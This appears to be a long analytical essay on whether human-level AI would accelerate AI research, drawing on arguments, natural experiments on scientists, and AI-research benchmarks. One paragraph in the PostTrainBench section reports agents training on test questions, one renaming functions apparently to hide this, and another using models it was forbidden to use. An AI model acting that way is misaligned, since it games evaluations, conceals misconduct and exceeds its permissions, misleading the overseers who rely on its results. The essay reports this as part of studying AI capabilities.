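### Whether better minds are just another tool

Even if individual intelligence matters, AI might change research no more than earlier inventions did. Chollet says people keep getting better at designing AI because the ability lies mostly in their shared tools. He says better brains would become part of this process and affect it "no more than any previous intelligence-enhancing technology".

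Chiang explains that such a process works through tools. Arabic numerals make multiplication easier than Roman numerals do, but they do not make anyone more intelligent, just as a wrench does not make anyone stronger. Isaac Newton could solve new problems after inventing calculus, but later mathematicians benefited more because they also used it to invent further methods. People 10,000 years ago could learn as well as people today. Tools have improved since then because people have used existing ones to make better ones.

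The software engineer Ramez Naam gave an industrial example in 2010, which Vinding quotes. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and the faster chips go into better computers that take over more of the design work on the next generation. Naam regards companies like Intel as superhuman intelligences that already improve themselves, and he points out that their growth has tended to slow as they have become larger. In a 2023 podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson also described firms as superintelligences that improve only slowly.

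Intel is a poor guide to what human-level AI would do. A company's growth can slow because it has run out of customers, even while its technology keeps improving. More importantly, Intel's computers did only part of the work of designing chips. Hundreds of people still had to think about each design, and faster chips did not make them think faster. By Amdahl's law, the speed of the whole process would depend increasingly on these people's work, which human-level AI could take over.

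Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Natural selection built human brains, which people used to develop methods such as science. They used these methods to gain knowledge, and the knowledge to solve practical problems such as building a bridge. Their methods and knowledge improved, but their brains stayed much the same. An AI system that invented a better way of storing memories, however, could use it in its own design, which would make it better at solving other problems.

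Yudkowsky compares this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received after t years is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. If the investor reinvests the interest instead, the total grows in proportion to itself, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and the solution is exponential growth, y = eᵐᵗ. He uses these equations to explain why a new feedback loop could break an old trend, but he does not think that equations this simple can describe a self-improving AI.

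The distinction is sound, but it matters less if research would gain little from better thinking, because a process that improves thinking would then help little too. The process has also turned out to be slower than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which an AI directly rewrites its own source code in memory. Today a better idea about AI design has to go through experiments, a manager's approval and a training run that may last months.

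Barak agrees with the critics that tools matter but thinks tools make progress accelerate. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He also says simulating a larger population of average humans at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery, though he expects future acceleration to come from better tools and understanding.

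Chiang also believes that innovation is speeding up, but Chollet says that scientific progress is linear, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science but blames human bureaucracies. Steady progress does not show that new tools added little. If the problems were getting harder, physicists may have needed computers just to maintain their earlier pace.

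The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view to Chollet's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and that its role is more likely to grow gradually than to jump when self-improvement becomes possible. They also doubt that more papers mean more progress, because human researchers in the field have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones. Millions of automated researchers trained on those papers could easily do the same. This is a good reason to expect less progress than the number of copies suggests, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that automation wouldn't help.

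In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best inventions to itself and uses each tool to build better ones. The closest real example he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that besides a few key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

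Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because the feedback was too weak. Engelbart's team had better tools, but its members still had ordinary human brains. One small team is too little evidence to settle the matter.

Hanson's point about small insights fits AI research well, since most gains there come from many small changes. It also implies, though Hanson did not say so, that if progress needs thousands of small insights, one brilliant system would not contribute much, but many ordinary ones might contribute a great deal. These systems would still miss whatever people learn only by using a product, so a company with many customers would have an advantage over one that worked in secret like UberTool.

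### Whether intelligence belongs to groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence was never a property of individuals. They write that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of connecting minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over longer periods than any of them could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

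They see something similar inside reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers prompted and amplified these debates and showed that they help explain why the models do better on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but the behaviour increases when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

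If one AI system can work like a small group, it is less clear that we should measure it against an individual. However, the same model produces every member's contributions. The members may catch each other's mistakes in reasoning, but they cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Evans and colleagues expect rapid progress to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because it has clear roles for a judge, attorneys and a jury, whoever fills them, and they think agents will need similar arrangements. If they are right, a laboratory running a million copies of an AI would get much more out of them by organising them well.

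Chiang starts from a similar idea but is more pessimistic. If an AI system as good as an average programmer ran 100 times as fast as a person, it would do a century of work in a year. At 1,000 lines of code a day, that is almost enough to write Windows XP, which supposedly had 45 million lines. But designing a more intelligent AI would take a major breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make, however much time they had.

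Chiang thinks breakthroughs come more often when many people draw on each other's work. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953 and stayed active for decades, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA. AI versions of Watson and Crick running at 100 times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

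He then asks how many AI systems it would take to replace human researchers. Only about one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so developers might have to create several thousand human-equivalent systems to get one physicist. The Manhattan Project drew its staff from the populations of the United States and Europe. He suggests that developers might need close to eight billion systems to match the innovation of the whole human race.

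This calculation leaves out copying. A country needs a large population to find enough physicists, but developers could make copies of a single AI physicist. Chiang is still right that numbers alone are not enough, because the copies would be less varied than human physicists and might miss ideas that come from an unusual background. His argument about isolation is also reasonable, but developers don't need to isolate their systems. An AI version of Crick could read every new paper and work with other biologists.

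### What training on human culture leaves out

Chollet compares an AI system without the right environment to a human raised in the jungle, who is "but a hairless ape". Language models start from a very different position, because their training data includes textbooks, research papers and code. Evans and colleagues relate this to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a cultural ratchet, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned instead of rediscovering it. They see a language model as this ratchet in the form of a working program. AI agents can also use human tools, such as programming languages and search engines.

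AI systems can use culture better than people can in some ways. Yudkowsky points out that every new human has to learn from scratch. Chollet himself gives this as a reason for slow progress in science, since researchers need ever more training and specialize in ever narrower fields. Even Thorstad grants that AI systems excel at handling large stocks of knowledge.

AI systems learn from human writing, which is a good reply to the claim that they lack culture. But a laboratory has several things that its AI systems will not get from public text.

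Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down. An experienced engineer may see from the shape of a curve that a training run is going wrong without being able to explain why. Papers rarely describe failed attempts, and companies keep much of what they learn private. Hanson warned in his 2023 conversation with Hanania that a machine may reason very fast and still lack the specific knowledge it needs. A company can give its own agents access to its code, logs and internal discussions, and the agents can learn more by running experiments. Someone using the same model outside the company could not give it nearly as much to learn from.

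Trust is also scarce. Researchers judge a surprising result partly by the record of whoever reports it. Suppose the 2,000 people in the made-up laboratory from the previous section receive 100,000 results a day from AI agents, and each result takes one person half an hour to check. Even if everyone spent eight hours a day checking, they would get through only 32,000. The laboratory would have to ignore most of the results or let agents check each other's work. If those agents were copies with the same blind spots, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

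Someone must also have the authority to allocate chips and decide which changes go into the main training run. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that general intelligence has legal and economic preconditions as well as computational ones, and that one of them is whatever makes an agent a participant in a system of rules instead of a tool within it. But a laboratory can let software allocate its chips without settling whether the software is a participant or a tool. If managers refuse to delegate these decisions, AI will contribute less, even if it could make them well.

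Access to physical laboratories is less of a problem for AI research than for biology or chemistry. An agent doesn't need a body to write code and start experiments on a remote computer. It still needs chips and electricity, and people have to build the factories and power stations that supply them.

A frontier company could therefore choose to give a human-level system most of what its human researchers have. The same system on a private computer would have its training, some public tools and very little compute. Critics who emphasise institutions are right that a system in that position would probably not improve frontier AI much, but neither would most human researchers working alone at home.

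### Which claims deny any improvement

Only the claim that brains are not a bottleneck could imply that human-level AI would not improve AI research at all. Taken literally, it means that adding minds would not help, however many or however fast, and that laboratories could lose most of their researchers without slowing down. That is very hard to believe. A weaker version, that chips and experiments hold back progress more than thinking does, is plausible. It limits how much AI could speed up research but leaves room for a substantial gain.

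What individuals have achieved alone is evidence against a lone AI system designing its own successor. AI could still contribute to a group, as human researchers do even though they cannot design a frontier model alone.

Those who say that civilisation already improves itself accept that AI will help. Chollet expects civilisation to use future AI systems to make AI more capable, but he denies that this will fundamentally change the pace of progress. Evans and colleagues expect the benefit to be very large, and they think it depends on how well people and agents work together.

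Hanson, Thorstad, Vinding, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that progress will be gradual or will eventually slow down. Their arguments make an intelligence explosion less likely but include no estimate of the initial gain in research speed. All of them are compatible with AI that doubles the speed of research or increases it by only a few per cent.

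## What studies of human research show about talent, teams and tools

It is hard to judge whether research depends more on able people or on their surroundings, because good universities usually hire talented scientists and then give them money, equipment and clever colleagues. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events such as wars and sudden deaths that change one of these inputs and leave the others largely unchanged.

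### Losing scientists and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing physical capital. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output usually varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

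People seem to have mattered more than buildings, but this does not show that exceptional ability mattered. A department's output is the papers its members write, so it would fall when people left even if none of them were especially gifted. In an earlier study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found no sign that the colleagues who stayed became less productive, so the departments apparently lost little beyond the dismissed scientists' own work.

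Buildings are also easier to replace than people, and many scientists of the time needed little equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of more recent fires, floods and explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less research, and the effect lasted. AI chips are expensive but fairly standard, so a company that lost a data centre could rent another if one had room. Its own training software would be harder to replace.

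In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. The war damaged 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists began to publish with a foreign affiliation. Collaborations with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%. Because the war affected people, buildings and contacts at once, we can't tell from the 10% figure which loss did the most harm.

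### What leading scientists do for other people's work

A sudden death removes one person and leaves everyone else's laboratory in place. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, and found 112 who had died suddenly while still doing research. On average, each of these "superstars" had written papers with 47 other medical-school researchers, which gave 5,267 pairs to study. The study compared these coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who had not died.

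After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and never recovered. The team weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal, so the measure reflects quality as well as quantity. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the coauthors were still using the star's last ideas and spending existing grants. When the team assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison group, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths caused the decline.

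The evidence suggests that the coauthors' output fell because they lost the star's ideas, more than because they lost the star's influence over grants and jobs. Coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2% of their output, while those at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Losses were greater when other scientists had cited the star heavily, but not when the star had been especially well funded. However, the sample was too small to show conclusively that coauthors with closer research topics lost more.

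If 47 equally productive coauthors each lose 5 to 8% of their output, the total loss is roughly what two to four of them would produce. That is a lot for one person to contribute on top of their own papers, though it is small compared with a whole field. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to fields that rely more on expensive equipment, and AI research is one of these.

A newer study with a similar design, Si and Wang's *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (2026), supports the main finding. It followed the coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and used the journals researchers published in to measure how similar their expertise was. Coauthors whose expertise was similar to the star's lost about 18% of their quality-weighted output relative to those whose expertise was moderately different. Coauthors with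 very different expertise did not show this loss in quality, but their number of papers fell by about 13.5% relative to the same middle group, perhaps because they could not easily replace the star's skills. This second pattern is less certain, because a formal test could not rule out a simpler relationship between difference in expertise and loss.

Leading scientists can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star's death, collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with the star published much more, and their work was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These newcomers came mostly from other fields and built on different earlier research. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant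 to challenge such a prominent person, since the stars had rarely used control over funding or journals to keep them out.

Together, the studies of researchers' deaths show that one able person can help close colleagues for years and still leave the field with too few alternatives. Counting only the collaborators' losses after a death would overstate the loss to the field.

### Scientists cut off from the frontier

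Researchers can also lose access to knowledge while keeping their colleagues and equipment. When the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its former partners. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened to 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930.

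The share of references to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. Scientists went on citing enemy research from before the war, which suggests that they had not seen the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite the enemy's work.

The team measured the damage by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the other side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists, though no less able than before, published about a third fewer papers than they would have if their output had followed the biologists' trend. The team estimated by the same method that Italian physicists, who had relied even more on enemy research, published about 55% fewer papers than a field that had relied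 only on leading research from home.

Most of the harm came from losing access to the very best work. Dependence on the top 1% of papers, ranked by citations over the following century, had at least twice the effect of dependence on the top 3%. Scientists who lost access to leading work also introduced fewer new scientific terms and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

War disrupts research in many other ways, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who did the most weapons work, and took account of war deaths. One weakness is that scientists who relied on foreign research from their own side also seem to have published less, with a drop about half as large as that among scientists who relied on enemy research. The smaller drop could be due to chance, but in the main analysis so could the difference between the two groups.

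Scientists with above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. They had more papers to lose, but the team also thinks that able scientists make better use of new knowledge. If so, talent and surroundings multiply each other's effects, and it makes little sense to ask which matters more. Better minds would then add the most where knowledge and equipment are already good, for example inside a frontier AI company. A system outside such a company would have less access to new knowledge, much like an American biochemist in 1916.

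### Talent and country of birth

The natural experiments change scientists' surroundings but do not measure their ability. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses a measure of ability from before their careers began, which is their scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems there, for a maximum of 42 points. The study follows all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000.

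Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations in later life, and with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics. Points on the hardest problems predicted success best. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics programmes. Differences in ability therefore seem to matter even among exceptionally able people.

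But participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Dividing these gaps by the gains per point suggests that, for both papers and citations, coming from a low-income country was roughly equivalent to scoring 13 points less, which is slightly more than one standard deviation in this very select group.

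The scores measure how well participants solved problems at about age 18, which depends on training as well as natural ability. The study also does not establish why the gap exists. Universities in poor countries have less money, but participants from those countries may also have preferred better-paid careers. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap for all low- and middle-income countries would have given the whole group about 10% more papers and 17% more citations.

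*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their teenage scores. American universities probably helped, but they may also have selected people with more drive or better early research, so the sixfold difference probably exaggerates the effect of the surroundings.

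A follow-up, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), matched past Olympiad participants in five subjects with winners of 126 scientific prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, roughly 40 times the rate among former undergraduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers found no prizewinners from the biology Olympiad and only one from chemistry. The biology contest began in 1990, so its participants have had less time to win prizes, but the chemistry contest dates from 1968. Early problem-solving skill may predict less in subjects that require laboratories and years of practical experience. AI research combines mathematics with large experiments, so it falls somewhere in between.

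### The growth of teams

Even the most talented researchers now mostly work with others. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was also 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

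These figures do not show that teamwork caused the results. Strong researchers may attract more collaborators, and promising projects may attract more money and therefore more people. Citations also favour some kinds of work over others. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often introduced new ones that replaced what came before.

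One explanation for the growth of teams is that researchers have become more narrowly specialised, as Chollet also described. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. A language model trained on the literature of many fields might need fewer collaborators to supply knowledge, but it would still need someone to run experiments and check results.

### Groups and the ability of their members

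Psychologists have tested directly whether clever groups consist of clever people. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which the team called collective intelligence, accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in groups' scores, much as general intelligence does in tests of individuals.

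This factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Squaring these numbers shows that individual intelligence accounted for about 2 to 4% of the differences between groups. The factor's correlation with members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes was 0.26. Groups also did worse when a few people dominated the conversation, with a correlation of −0.41, but the researchers recorded who spoke in only some of the groups.

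Bates and Gupta (2017) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the idea that taking turns or including more women made a group more intelligent.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. The correlations of 0.15 and 0.19 are based on uncorrected test scores, and errors in short tests make correlations look weaker. Bates and Gupta also used models that try to remove these errors, which makes the relationship look stronger. Their sample was less than half as large, so their estimates are less precise.

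*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis so far, supports the original team on some points. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How well members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. Woolley was one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent check.

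Individual ability probably matters more than the first study suggested, and cooperation probably matters more than Bates and Gupta found. But none of these experiments closely resembles research. The participants were mostly strangers who worked together briefly on tasks that needed little specialist knowledge, whereas a laboratory keeps people together for years and can move them to jobs that suit them.

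### The collective brain

According to the collective brain hypothesis, a society's inventiveness depends more on its size, connections and shared knowledge than on its cleverest members. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, set it out in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). People copy skills imperfectly, so a small population can lose a difficult technique when the few people who know it die. A large population is more likely to include someone who copies the technique perfectly or improves it by luck, and everyone else can then learn from that person.

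Much of the evidence comes from Pacific islands. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) counts the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten traditional societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands may also have helped. Yap, with many contacts but fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, while Manus, which was more isolated but had 13,000 people, had 28. However, the Trobriand Islands had only 19 kinds, despite having 8,000 people and plenty of contact.

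The sample has only ten societies, and Hawaii is so much larger than the rest that it strongly affects the result. Causation could also run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the theory's models make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. They also pointed out that studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no link between population and tools. The environment may explain more about hunter-gatherers' tools, because people who could starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised equipment.

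Laboratory experiments can show causation because researchers assign people to groups. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Players saw how to make both at the start and could later copy each other. Larger groups were better at keeping both skills and improved them more often.

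In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues tested how the number of teachers affects learners' skill. In chains of ten "generations", each learner received help from either one or five people in the previous generation. When the task was to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software, skill rose over the generations with five teachers but not with one. When the task was to tie climbing knots that experts had taught to the first generation, skill fell in both cases, but less with five teachers.

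Having more people to learn from does not always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019) asked 543 people to build paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw one earlier participant's planes. Those who saw more people's planes had better designs to choose from, but they may have had too much to remember to copy the best ones.

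When everyone can see everyone else's work, their ideas can also become too similar. Derex and Boyd (2016) reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within human populations* that partly connected groups developed more complex solutions in a computer game than fully connected groups did. The separated players tried different approaches and could combine them later. A laboratory running many AI agents might do better if it kept some of them apart for a while.

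The experiments give fairly good evidence that a group's size and the connections between its members can affect what the group knows. They do not show that individual ability is unimportant, because participants were assigned to groups without regard to ability, and none of the experiments tested what would happen if every member were much cleverer.

### From human minds to machine minds

All these studies compare people with each other, and human brains are much alike. The Olympiad results show that small differences at the top of the human range are associated with large differences in output, but they can't show whether the trend continues beyond that range.

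The ability to copy AI systems makes an even bigger difference. After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output never fully recovered, presumably because they could not replace the star's knowledge and ideas. If an AI system became that good a collaborator, every team could have a copy. The 5 to 8% estimate measures the effect of losing one human colleague in biology, so it cannot be used to predict how much each team's output would rise.

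People also share knowledge slowly, and experimental groups lose much of their knowledge because someone forgets or miscopies it. Software can pass on a file without errors. AI systems may therefore have less need for large populations to preserve knowledge, but may still benefit from them as a source of different ideas.

Most of the natural experiments also measure what happens when research loses something, whereas human-level AI would add something. An exception is Borjas and Doran (2012), *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, which studied the sudden arrival of many Soviet mathematicians in the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. It found that Americans who worked on the same topics became less productive, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but there was no evidence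 that they greatly increased the total.

Universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. For AI agents, the scarce resource would be chips. Without more chips, the agents too might mostly displace work that a company's researchers were already doing.

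## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

AI systems can now attempt AI research themselves, so researchers can test their abilities directly instead of inferring them from studies of human scientists. In every test so far, people have settled part of the work in advance. How much varies widely, from tests where the system only has to speed up an existing program to tests where it has to find an idea, test it and write up the result.

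### Reaching a goal that someone else has set

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

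The company warns against reading 52 as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The human figure also doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. But the task stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months reflects a large improvement.

In July 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test of whether AI models could improve code that people had already optimised heavily. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR started six AI models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on compute and its own running costs. OpenAI's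 GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from two older models were noise.

METR estimated, partly from interviews with two of the most active contributors, that each 1% took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%, though the estimate is very uncertain. For budgets of up to $3,300, the best AI model was better value than people. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

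Together, the two tests suggest that AI systems find the easy gains very quickly and then run into diminishing returns, as people do. Engineers at a frontier company have worked on its training code for years, so that code is probably more like the NanoGPT record than the code in Anthropic's test.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a larger task with less help. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100 chip to post-train a small language model, which had only been pre-trained, to score as high as possible on a given benchmark. The agents had no starter code or training data, but could search the web for both. The team used four small models and seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, creative writing and function calling, in which a model must fill in a software command with exactly the right values.

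In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before any post-training and 51.1% when their developers had post-trained them. Even the gain over 7.5% is less impressive than it looks, because before post-training the models often failed by answering in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they scored 18.1% without any further training.

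Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. One raised the function-calling score of Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of working on a single skill, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. But the agent had only ten chip-hours for post-training, and companies use thousands.

Newer agents have come much closer to matching the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the official version, closing about 79% of the gap. It did better than the developers on function calling, which software can check exactly (93.5% against 84%), but far worse on creative writing, which has no exact test (13.6% against 49.2%).

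Some agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run for cheating, and in one group of agents it flagged 23 instances of training on test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in the copied questions, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but used them after failing for several hours to get good results any other way. Runs that the checker caught received the untrained model's score, so the agents gained nothing from cheating in those runs, but in a real laboratory someone would have to notice the cheating before they could discount the result.

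### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, summarizes a model's results on many tasks in a single number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and on RE-Bench, its earlier set of open-ended machine-learning research problems.

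In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

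AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, which its own staff do routinely, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified. The human times are for people who come to a project with little or no background, such as a new hire, and someone who already knows the code may be much faster. So a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that AI can do half of the jobs that take a researcher three or four days. Many of the longest human times are also estimates. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks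 of eight hours or more.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam uses figures like this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. That is probably true, but OpenAI's and METR's task times may also measure different things. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a task that takes them three hours could take a newcomer a day or more, and METR would count it as a much longer task.

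### Choosing the next experiment

Scores on research tasks depend on both coding skill and research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the two by having the tested AI model only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Human experts used the same coding system, which had no information about whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

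Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published one unused task. Its goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the chosen text, and the model's score is its average accuracy at predicting good-quality text in each language. All the languages count equally, but the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language the same share and repeats the Zulu pages until they fill theirs. The researcher can use the result as a baseline when deciding whether to filter out spam, repeat less Zulu or reorder the pages.

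Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours overall. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

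The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by this model cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

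Recent models reach a given score much sooner, but their best scores are still rising at the old pace. Final scores, measured as improvement over a naive solution relative to the expert's improvement, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Even so, reaching the same result with half the computing is very valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips.

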